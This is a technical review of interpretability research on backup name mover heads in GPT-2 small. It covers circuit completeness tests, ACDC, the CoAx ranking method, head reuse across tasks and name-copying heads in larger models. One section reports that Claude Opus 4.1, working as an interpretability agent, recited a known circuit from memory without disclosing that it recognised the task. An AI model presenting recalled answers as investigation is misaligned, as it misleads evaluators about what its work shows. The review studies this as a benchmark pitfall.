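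This is nearly a straight line, and Ahmad and colleagues could cite it as support. But the freezing experiment showed that the model also relies on this rise. "Backup" still fairly describes that role, as long as it does not imply that the heads were inactive before or that they detect a failure.

The disagreement over 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 is therefore mostly about how to describe their behavior. The facts are still disputed for 10.1 and 10.6, because the dose experiment showed almost no response, while Gong and colleagues report a clear one for 10.6. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component with almost no coupling in the intact model activates under ablation.

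### Dropout as a possible cause

Neither account explains why training produced heads that make up for one another. Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. A model trained this way might well learn to tolerate missing parts. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout of either activations or layers. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. They describe their first examples as largely anecdotal, and these concern whole layers recalling facts, not single heads copying names. Even so, the examples show that this general kind of compensation can arise without dropout. Dropout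 could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and testing that would require training the same model with and without it.

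## Detecting backup heads and completing the circuit

A proposed circuit can match the full model on ordinary prompts even if it omits the model's backup heads, because these heads contribute little while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model made of two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂. The model combines their outputs with OR, so it gives the right answer if either circuit does.

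Suppose that circuits C₁ and C₂ each produce a logit difference of 3 alone, and also produce 3 together. A researcher who finds only C₁ has an explanation that matches the intact model's score. If the researcher then knocks out C₁, the model still scores 3 because C₂ is working, but the explanation has no parts left and scores 0. The omission becomes visible only when the researcher removes the same components from both the model and the explanation.

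GPT-2 small's backup heads are partly active in the intact model and their response is graded, so the model is not a strict OR gate. It still has the same kind of redundancy, so a circuit without backup heads can look better than it is.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues use two criteria to check for this. F is the average logit difference and C is the circuit, as in the minimality test. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in set K.

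faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A circuit is faithful if the first number is small. It is complete if the second number is small for every set K of its own heads. When K is empty the two numbers are equal, so completeness is the stricter requirement.

The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is why Wang and colleagues credit it with 87% of the model's performance. In an appendix, they report a logit difference of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be only 74%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backups, has a gap of only 0.1.

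Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways:

| How they chose K | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Small gaps | Model does much better than the circuit |
| A whole class of heads | Small gaps | Model does much better than the circuit |
| Greedy search for large gaps | Gaps of up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

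The simpler circuit fails the class test for the reason the OR example suggests. Removing the name movers leaves the circuit with no heads that copy names to the output, while the full model keeps 95% of its logit difference after the same removal.

The larger circuit does better but still does not fully match the model. Removing the name movers lowers the full model's score by about 0.18. In the appendix's figures, the same removal lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11, a drop nearly three times as large, even though the circuit contains all eight backup heads. Heads outside the circuit probably supply some of the compensation that the circuit lacks.

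In the greedy search, Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time, choosing each from ten randomly drawn circuit heads. The largest gap they found, 3.09, is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit and the model behave very differently on that set. (The faithfulness result is also 87%, by coincidence.) The true worst case could be larger, since the search covered few sets. The published pseudocode also picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, although the text describes maximizing the gap between circuit and model.

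Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. But each of the four sets they list contains at least one induction head, at least one previous token head, and a name mover or negative name mover. Only one contains a backup head, 11.2. The largest gaps may therefore come less from missing backup name movers than from redundancy in how the model detects the repeated name, which the circuit also fails to capture.

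### Why automated searches tend to omit backups

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another, and removes the edges that seem not to matter:

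1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the task is absent.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, cut the edge permanently.

In the IOI example that Conmy and colleagues present, every head that ACDC kept belongs to the 2022 circuit. This is good evidence that the algorithm adds few irrelevant heads, but it does not show how many relevant heads the algorithm drops.

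ACDC is likely to prune backup heads. When it tests the edge from a backup head to the output, the name movers are still working, so cutting the edge changes little. Testing a name mover's edge to the output doesn't expose the backups either, because the name mover's edges to later heads are still in place at that point and those heads receive their usual input. A lower threshold would keep more of the backup heads, but also more heads that don't matter.

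Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC and two other methods by how well they recovered published circuits, and ACDC did best on IOI. They also found that all the methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. These scores are hard to interpret for backup heads, because a method could describe the intact model perfectly and still score lower for omitting heads that Wang and colleagues found only by disabling parts of the model.

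Gong and colleagues summarize *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) as showing that standard discovery methods can miss redundant, OR-like paths, and that combining noising with denoising recovers them. Noising puts a corrupted output into a normal run, and denoising puts a normal output into a corrupted run. In the OR example, noising C₁ alone changes nothing because C₂ still works, but denoising C₁ alone restores the right answer. This fits what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads most like name movers ranked far higher when the researchers inserted their normal outputs than when they replaced those outputs.

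### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads that the researcher already knows to be important, and look for other heads that matter more once that set is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), compares two ablations of each candidate head u:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits, z₀.
2. Remove u alone. Its effect is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u removed).
3. Restore u, remove the three name movers and store the new logits, z_S.
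4. Remove u as well. Its effect is now δ(u | S) = z_S − z(S and u removed).
5. Subtract the size of the first effect from the size of the second.

The last step gives the score:

CoAx score = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary. For a set of logit changes v, it is the average over prompts of

Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that all the logits share, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The calculation does not use the right answer, although the researcher has to supply the name movers.

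Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If removing a head lowers the logit for "Mary" by d and does not change the logit for "John", E is 0.8 × 0.2 × d², or 0.16d².

| Head | d with name movers | d without them | E with | E without | CoAx score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly dormant backup | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
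| Slightly active backup | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.0384 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that always matters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Head that reverses direction | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the intact model, a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head both have zero effect, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues. Gradients do not distinguish them either. In the proof's invented model, the formula multiplies the backup head's activation by zero while the primary heads are present, so the gradient with respect to that activation is also zero.

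The table also shows why the subtraction matters. Ranking heads using only the damaged model would give the same rank to the head that always matters and the dormant backup.

The last row shows a weakness of E, which ignores sign. A head that goes from harming the right answer to helping it by the same amount therefore scores zero. This could affect real heads. In the total effects Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, 11.2 and the negative name mover 10.7 both went from harming the right answer to helping it by a smaller amount. Their experiment used a different kind of ablation and measured only the logit difference, so it does not determine the two heads' CoAx scores.

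A second proof explains what the score captures. Two heads interact if removing both has an effect different from the sum of removing each alone:

interaction(u, s) = δ(u and s) − δ(u) − δ(s)

Groups of three or more heads can also interact in ways that no pair accounts for. The change in a head's effect when the name movers are ablated equals the sum of all its interactions with them. With three name movers, that sum has seven terms: three for single name movers, three for pairs and one for all three. CoAx measures this sum directly, without separating the terms. Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 ablated runs over the set of prompts, compared with 567 for a version that calculates only pairwise interactions.

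### How well the ranking recovers the eight heads

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They used four samples of 96 prompts each and scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random order scores 0.5 on average. CoAx scored 0.941, which means it misordered about 63 of the 1,064 pairs of one backup head and one other head.

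The table compares CoAx with other ways of ranking the heads. The last column shows results for the same test with only the 33 candidates in layers 9 to 11.

| Ranking based on | Name movers removed? | All layers | Layers 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | No | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | No | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | Yes | 0.758 | – |
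| Co-activation with the name movers | No | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Change in the gradient method's score | Both states | 0.938 | – |
| CoAx | Both states | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Attention to the IO name | No | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct contribution | Both states | 0.971 | 0.887 |

The gradient method is a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of ablating a head by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the logit difference. This variant, GradDrop, repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which makes compensation in a later layer less likely to cancel a head's direct effect. On the intact model, it still scores only 0.665. When Gong and colleagues used the change in its estimates after removing the name movers, it scored 0.938, practically the same as CoAx. Comparing the model before and after the removal therefore matters much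 more than exactly how importance is measured.

The results for co-activation and attention are consistent with the proof, which covers only a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and concerns perfectly dormant backups. Both methods use only the intact model, but they measure other properties that can reveal real backup heads. Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with the name movers' outputs across prompts, and the attention ranking uses how much the head attends from END to "Mary". On average, backup heads give 0.19 of their attention to the IO name, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

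Depth also explains much of the high scores. All eight backup heads are in the last three layers, so a ranking that put those layers first and was otherwise random would average 0.906. Co-activation scores only slightly higher, at 0.93. Within the last three layers, co-activation and attention fall below 0.8 while CoAx stays at 0.909, so CoAx's score does not come from depth alone.

The top of CoAx's ranking is less impressive than its ROC-AUC. Only four of the eight documented backup heads are in its top eight, and only six are in its top twenty. Random choice would put about half a backup head in the top eight on average, or about two if it chose only from the last three layers, so CoAx is clearly informative.

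Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gives an ROC-AUC of 0.984 and puts all eight heads in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as their main method because the proof about interactions applies to it directly and division becomes unstable when a head's effect in the intact model is close to zero. The difference between the two versions is not statistically significant.

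Other results depend on the type of ablation. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, CoAx's score rises to 0.974 and single ablation's rises from 0.603 to 0.753. Measurements on the intact model therefore provide more information about the backups than the main comparison suggests, though still much less than comparing states does.

CoAx also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt task performance, and in how much it changed the model's predictions. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, and adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the score to 0.74. But the researcher doesn't need to know every name mover, since removing just one of them gave 0.94.

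### Freezing, completing and knocking out the selected heads

Gong and colleagues then took the top eight heads from each ranking and tested whether those heads do the work of a backup. They repeated the freezing test that they had used on the documented backups. In the completion test, they added the chosen heads to a circuit that lacked the backups, and compared how much the circuit and the model lost without their name movers:

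incompleteness = |(F(M) − F(M∖S)) − (F(C) − F(C∖S))|

S is the set of three name movers. The formula is narrower than the 2022 criterion because it tests only one knockout and leaves out any gap that existed beforehand. The losses of 0.18 and 0.51 from the 2022 paper give its circuit an incompleteness of 0.33 by this formula, close to the 0.30 that Gong and colleagues measured for the documented circuit.

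The knockout test compares removing the name movers together with the chosen heads to removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. The distance is the average absolute difference between the two resulting logit differences.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Knockout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
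| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Without any added heads, the circuit has an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the CoAx heads halves it, a slightly larger reduction than adding the documented backups gives. Freezing the CoAx heads also hurts the model's performance more than freezing the documented backups does. These results support the claim that CoAx finds heads involved in the compensation, including some not on the 2022 list.

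Neither test is enough to identify a backup head. The GradDrop set contains no documented backups, yet freezing it worsens performance by 1.36. The set chosen by effect after removing the name movers contains only one documented backup, and freezing it barely changes performance. Yet this set gives the lowest incompleteness of any set. A set of heads can therefore bring the circuit's loss close to the model's without reproducing how the model compensates. Gong and colleagues draw the same conclusion and use the knockout test as a further check.

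They describe the CoAx result on that test as a close match, which overstates the evidence. Removing the name movers and the documented backups leaves an average logit difference of only about 1.27, so CoAx's typical discrepancy of 0.99 is large. Random sets of eight heads have an average discrepancy of 1.24, which is not much worse. CoAx has a clearer advantage over the full set of predictions at END, where its divergence from the documented knockout is 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random sets.

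The test does at least distinguish similarity from general damage to the task. Removing the GradDrop heads along with the name movers reduces accuracy to 18%, compared with 71% for the documented backups and 78% for the CoAx heads. The GradDrop heads are important to the task in general, but that doesn't make them backups.

### What agreement with the 2022 list proves

The eight labels come from a knockout experiment with a cut-off that Wang and colleagues described as arbitrary, so they are not an independent standard. In the main comparison, ranking heads by the change in direct contribution scores 0.971, against 0.941 for CoAx. This ranking is also the closest to the measurement that produced the labels, so its lead may reflect that similarity more than a greater ability to find backups.

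The knockout test has the same limitation. It scores methods against the documented backups, so a method that found a better set of heads would score worse.

Gong and colleagues addressed the problem by building a second list without removing any name movers. They selected heads that attend to the IO name from END and whose weights copy names, then ranked them by direct contribution in the intact model. The top three were the three name movers. After excluding heads whose contributions came close to those of the name movers, they had five weak contributors left. Three are documented backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6.

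CoAx scored 0.983 on the new list, while single ablation scored only 0.444. Across 20 versions of the list with different cut-offs, CoAx scored between 0.970 and 0.992. The five heads also behaved like backups when the researchers removed the name movers. Their direct contribution rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers.

This is better evidence than agreement with the 2022 labels alone, because the knockout played no part in choosing the heads. It also strengthens the case for head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues had found to respond to the name movers more strongly than several of the documented backups do. Ranking 11.6 highly counts as an error under the 2022 list but as correct under the new one.

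The new list still depends on how backup heads are defined. It requires attention to the IO name, so it favours heads that resemble name movers and may exclude heads such as 11.2, which attends mainly to the subject yet mattered most in the 2022 minimality test. Both lists are also very short. With eight positive examples, the 95% confidence interval for CoAx's score runs from 0.885 to 0.986. The score varies much less between prompt samples (0.004), but this shows only that the ranking is stable for this model and these labels. Gong and colleagues turned to other circuits and models for evidence that does not depend on labelled heads.

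### Language models that can recite the circuit

The published circuit has a further problem as a benchmark for automated interpreters, systems in which a language model designs experiments and explains what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The system receives the heads of a known circuit, examines their attention patterns and outputs, runs patching experiments and proposes a role for each head. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matches these explanations to the published ones.

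The system seemed competitive with human experts across six circuits. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. It correctly named all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, but wrongly added 1.4 and 2.2 to the three duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

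This kind of recall is easy to miss. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. Its answers also contained errors, which could have passed for honest mistakes in an investigation.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones:

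result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had only been reciting, its accuracy should have stayed high at every α, so the experimental results did matter. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still make out the pattern in the noisy data or because it was filling the gaps from memory. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

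Even a good score on this benchmark would be little evidence that a method can find backup heads. Its version of the GPT-2 small circuit omits the eight backups in the 2022 circuit and keeps the other 18 heads, in six groups. Adding the backups would make the test harder, but a language model trained on the literature might recite their labels too. CoAx avoids this problem because it is a fixed calculation on the outputs of the model being studied.

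Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check explanations without a known correct explanation to compare them against. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, because heads with the same function should be interchangeable. By this measure, the name movers are closer to one another than to heads from other groups. The test would probably also fail on dormant backups, since swapping two heads that both contribute little barely changes the predictions, whether or not the heads have the same function. The swap would be more informative if the researcher removed the name movers first.

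## The same heads in other tasks, and backup heads in other models

The knockout experiments on the eight backup heads cover only one task in one model. They don't show whether the same heads work in other tasks, whether other models have name-copying heads that take over after a knockout, or whether other models compensate for lost heads in some other way.

Head 10.10 also contributes to a second task, as a main contributor rather than a backup. Larger models contain many heads that can copy names, but the studies of those models described here did not run the knockout experiment that would show whether one head takes over from another. Most evidence of compensation in other models concerns other behaviours, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

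A head that copies names or appears in two circuits counts as a backup only if its contribution grows after a knockout.

### Head 10.10 in the acronym circuit

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* studies prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which GPT-2 small should continue with "WVZ". The model predicts the three letters one at a time. The researchers built 800 prompts from unusual combinations of nouns, so that the model was unlikely to have memorized the acronyms. Their score, the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, averages 2.22.

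They found the relevant heads by activation patching, using prompts in which they had changed some of the words. Changing the word whose letter comes next revealed the heads that supply the letter. Changing the words before it revealed the heads that carry information about the earlier part of the phrase.

| Head | Role in the acronym circuit | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover | None |
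| **10.10** | **Letter mover** | **Backup name mover** |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Name mover |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | None |
| 5.8 | Carries information about earlier words | Induction head |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads | Previous token heads |
| 1.0 | Previous token head | None |

Five of the eight heads in this circuit also belong to the IOI circuit, but 10.10 is the only backup name mover among them.

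A letter mover does much the same thing as a name mover. GPT-2 small splits "Zipper" into two tokens, " Z" and "ipper". When the model is predicting the third letter, the letter movers attend to " Z" and raise the score of "Z" without the space. The weights support this account, since the sum of the four heads' OV circuits maps each capital letter with a space to the same letter without one. But the pattern is faint for 8.11 alone, so the combined result does not show how well 10.10 copies letters by itself.

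Head 10.10 has a second role. When the researchers changed the earlier words, heads 10.10, 5.8 and 8.11 mattered most at the position where the model makes its prediction. Head 10.10 attends partly to the end of the previous word, where previous token heads have left information about that word's capital letter. The effects in this experiment were smaller, probably because the model can get the same information more easily from the letters it has already written.

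Head 10.10 is a main contributor to this task in the intact model. When the researchers patched only this head and left the others, including name mover 9.9, working normally, the score fell for all three letters. The head is easier to overlook in IOI, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a similar test and ranked 10.10 and the three other backup heads that most resemble name movers 15th or lower among the model's 144 heads.

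These results do not show whether 10.10 would also compensate for 9.9 in the acronym task. Testing that would require removing 9.9 and measuring 10.10's direct effect again. The researchers mean-ablated the 136 heads outside the circuit, and the score stayed at least as high as the full model's. But a circuit can match the full model without including its backups, so this test does not rule out a backup role for the other seven heads.

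Not every task uses the same heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports essentially no overlap, either in the heads or in what they do, between the IOI circuit and the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The reuse of head 10.10 in the acronym task makes sense because that task and IOI both require the model to copy something from earlier in the prompt.

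The name movers' weights also suggest that these heads have uses beyond IOI. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* introduces MAPS, a method for classifying heads from their weights, and finds that each of the three name movers and two negative name movers implements many other relations between words. It gives no such results for the eight backup heads.

### IOI prompts that repeat both names

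Changing the IOI prompt is a smaller step than changing the task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences that mention the indirect object again:

- **DoubleIO:** After the opening clause about the store, the prompt adds that "Mary was happy". Both names then occur twice.
- **TripleIO:** The prompt also adds that "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

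The right answer is still "Mary", but removing every repeated name no longer works, because both names are repeated. GPT-2 small nevertheless does fairly well on DoubleIO prompts, with an average logit difference of 2.12, which makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John".

Nainani and colleagues expected the 2022 circuit to fail on these prompts. Instead, it had a larger logit difference than the full model.

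| Prompt | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit does better because researchers test it by mean-ablating every connection outside it. The only name position that the 2022 circuit connects to the duplicate token heads is the second "John", so the test removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal to avoid "John", which happens to be right every time. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

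Adding the missing connections from the repeated "Mary" brings the circuit's logit difference closer to the full model's. DoubleIO needs 10 connections beyond the original 110, and the enlarged circuit accounts for 77% of the full model's logit difference. TripleIO needs 20 extra connections, and its circuit accounts for 79%.

Nainani and colleagues report that these circuits reuse all 26 heads of the 2022 circuit. The 26 include the eight backup heads, but this is weak evidence that the backups do anything on these prompts, because the researchers started from the complete 2022 circuit and added connections to it. Their evidence of reuse comes from path patching, which they describe for the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads, duplicate token heads and previous token heads.

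They also looked for additional name movers and found no other head with a large enough direct effect to qualify. The regular name movers were working during this search, so a backup head would have shown only its ordinary contribution. The result is consistent with the backups contributing little in the intact model, as they do on ordinary IOI prompts, but it doesn't show whether they would take over if the name movers were removed.

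The altered prompts could be useful for studying the backups without ablation. In the full model, the name movers' attention changes more between original and altered prompts than it does in the circuit, and the preference for "Mary" weakens. If the name movers write "Mary" less strongly on DoubleIO prompts, the fixed response that Ahmad and colleagues describe implies that heads such as 10.2 and 11.2 will favour "Mary" more. A rise in these heads' contributions would suggest that they respond to ordinary variation between sentences as well as to ablation.

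This comparison would need care because the extra "Mary" also changes the signals from the S-inhibition heads, and the backup heads may read those signals directly. The experiment would also need prompts with the names in both orders, because GPT-2 small does better on DoubleIO when the indirect object's name comes first, and previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name appears first.

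### GPT-2 medium has mover heads, but their backups are untested

Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), because GPT-2 small performed poorly on a second task they wanted to compare with IOI. They used 1,000 prompts. In one, Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at a school, Robert gives away a ring, and the model has to name the person who receives it. GPT-2 medium always gave the right name, here "Matthew", a higher score than the wrong one.

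The researchers used path patching, but with a different kind of comparison prompt from the 2022 study. Theirs keeps the same two names and changes who gives the ring, so the right answer becomes "Robert". Patching in a head's output from that prompt gives the model evidence for the wrong name, while an output from the 2022 study's three-name prompt favours neither name. The effect sizes in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

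Merullo and colleagues found three kinds of heads near the end of the circuit:

- **Mover heads:** 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 are among the heads that attend to "Matthew" and copy it.
- **Inhibition heads:** 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer the movers away from "Robert". (Parts of the paper give the last one as 13.14.)
- **Negative mover head:** 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its score.

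They write that all the components in the 2022 circuit are active in GPT-2 medium, which, taken literally, would include the backup name movers. But they measured direct effects by patching one head at a time in the intact model, which doesn't show how a head behaves when the name movers are removed. Their experiments therefore establish that GPT-2 medium has copying heads, but leave open whether it has backups for them.

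There is some reason to expect redundancy, because many heads in the last third of the model contribute to copying, and when the researchers traced which earlier heads guide the movers, it made no noticeable difference which subset of movers they used. However, heads that all copy the name in the intact model would count as backups for one another only if some of them contributed more after the others were removed.

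This also makes the knockout harder to design. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could separate three name movers with large direct effects from eight heads with small ones. If a researcher removed only 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 from GPT-2 medium, any increase in the remaining movers' output could be hard to separate from what they were already contributing. Removing every mover would avoid this problem but might also remove the backups.

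### A negative head that helps the right answer

Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also complicates the comparison with GPT-2 small, because it lowers the score of the wrong name. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, so they can offset part of a knockout's effect by lowering it less. Head 19.1 is the most important single head for GPT-2 medium's logit difference, and it already helps the correct answer when the name movers are intact.

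GPT-2 medium therefore can't recover through head 19.1 in quite the same way, because the head has no penalty on "Matthew" to relax. It could compensate only by suppressing "Robert" more strongly.

Head 19.1 might keep helping even if the movers were removed. Merullo and colleagues found that its attention is guided mainly by heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. None of these is a mover listed above, and they are mostly different from the heads that guide the movers. Inhibition head 12.3 also writes against the name it attends to, so it too could favour the right answer without going through a mover.

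As a made-up example, suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4, with 2 coming from the movers and 2 from 19.1. Removing the movers would leave a logit difference of 2 if no other component changed. A researcher who saw only the final logit difference might conclude that backups had restored half of the loss, when they had restored none of it. Measuring the direct contributions before and after the knockout would avoid this mistake.

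Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be better at separating what its positive and negative heads attend to. If so, the compensation in GPT-2 small, where negative heads account for a large share of the repair, may be a poor guide to how larger models respond. But they compared only two models, and they say more work is needed to tell whether size is the cause.

### Idle heads are not necessarily backups

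Merullo and colleagues' second task, Colored Objects, shows how a head can be idle without being a backup. A typical prompt starts with an example question and its answer, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always predicts one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

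The model uses many of the same heads for Colored Objects as for IOI. Among the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two tasks share 25 of 32. Mover heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute 28% and 13% of the logit difference on Colored Objects, so they copy colours as well as names. Head 19.15 also helps the model name capital cities, and 14.14 helps it complete a range of years.

Head 19.1 contributes only about 1% on Colored Objects. It gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% to the colour words. The inhibition heads attend to colours but do not single out the wrong ones, and they slightly lower the model's performance.

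To see whether these heads could help, the researchers forced them to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting the inhibition heads' attention made the movers attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled the movers' average contribution to the logit difference. Inhibition heads and movers therefore interact much as they do in IOI.

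This experiment shows that a head that normally has little effect can have a large one when it attends to the right position. The backup heads in GPT-2 small appear to depend on a similar change in attention. However, Merullo and colleagues set the correct attention themselves, using their knowledge of which colours were wrong, whereas a backup head has to change its behaviour on its own when another component is missing.

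### Name copying in larger models

MAPS surveys name-copying heads more broadly. The table gives the results for six larger models. The total number of heads is the number of layers multiplied by the heads per layer.

| Model | Total heads | Name copiers | Share of heads | Name suppressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1,200 | 71 | 5.9% | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 25 | 2.4% | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 27 | 2.6% | 9 |
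| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 23 | 1.6% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 3 | 0.3% | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 14 | 0.3% | 8 |

In GPT-2 small, by comparison, 24 of 144 heads (17%) are name copiers. Name copiers thus appear in several families of models but make up a much smaller share of the heads in the larger models.

The low counts for Llama call for some caution, because the models were not all tested in the same way. Llama's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the other models, so it can represent the same word in more ways. To allow for this, the researchers accepted a name among a Llama head's top three tokens, whereas heads in the other models had to rank it first. They also left out the first MLP in their analysis of Llama-3.1 70B, because that gave better results.

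Even the models with few name copiers have some strong ones. The best head copies 71% of the tested names in Llama-3.1 8B and 83% in Llama-3.1 70B, well above the 15% threshold. The strongest name suppressors score 72% and 66%, respectively. Both models have heads that could in principle act like GPT-2 small's name movers and negative name movers.

Merullo and colleagues identified mover heads in GPT-2 medium, and MAPS classifies all of them as either name copiers or heads that map countries to their capitals. It also finds 46 heads in the same model with similar abilities that earlier studies had not recognized.

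These counts give little information about the number of backup heads, because most name copiers in GPT-2 small are neither name movers nor backups, and MAPS does not measure where a head attends.

### Removing the copying heads all at once

The MAPS researchers removed name-copying heads from five of these models to test whether they had classified the heads correctly. They gave each model examples of repeated names, such as "John-> John; Donna-> Donna", followed by a new name to repeat. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt.

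| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 133 | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143 | 100% | 3% | 99% |
| Pythia 12B | 150 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |

The removed sets contain many more heads than the name copiers counted in the previous table, because they also include heads that score above zero but below the threshold. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, only 3 of the 70 removed heads count as name copiers.

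The results are good evidence that these heads matter for repeating names. Removing the same number of random heads usually has little effect, and removing these heads leaves most of the models close to their original accuracy on comparison tasks that depend on other relations. For example, Llama-3.1 8B falls from 94% to 90%, and Pythia 12B rises from 90% to 92%. The largest drops are in GPT-2 xl, from 71% to 60%, and Llama-3.1 70B, from 97% to 83%. Pythia 6.9B had no suitable comparison task.

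The experiment removes the heads most likely to serve as backups along with the heads that normally copy the name, so the resulting collapse in accuracy doesn't show that larger models lack backups. The same problem would arise in GPT-2 small if a researcher knocked out the name movers and all the backup heads together and never tried knocking out the name movers alone.

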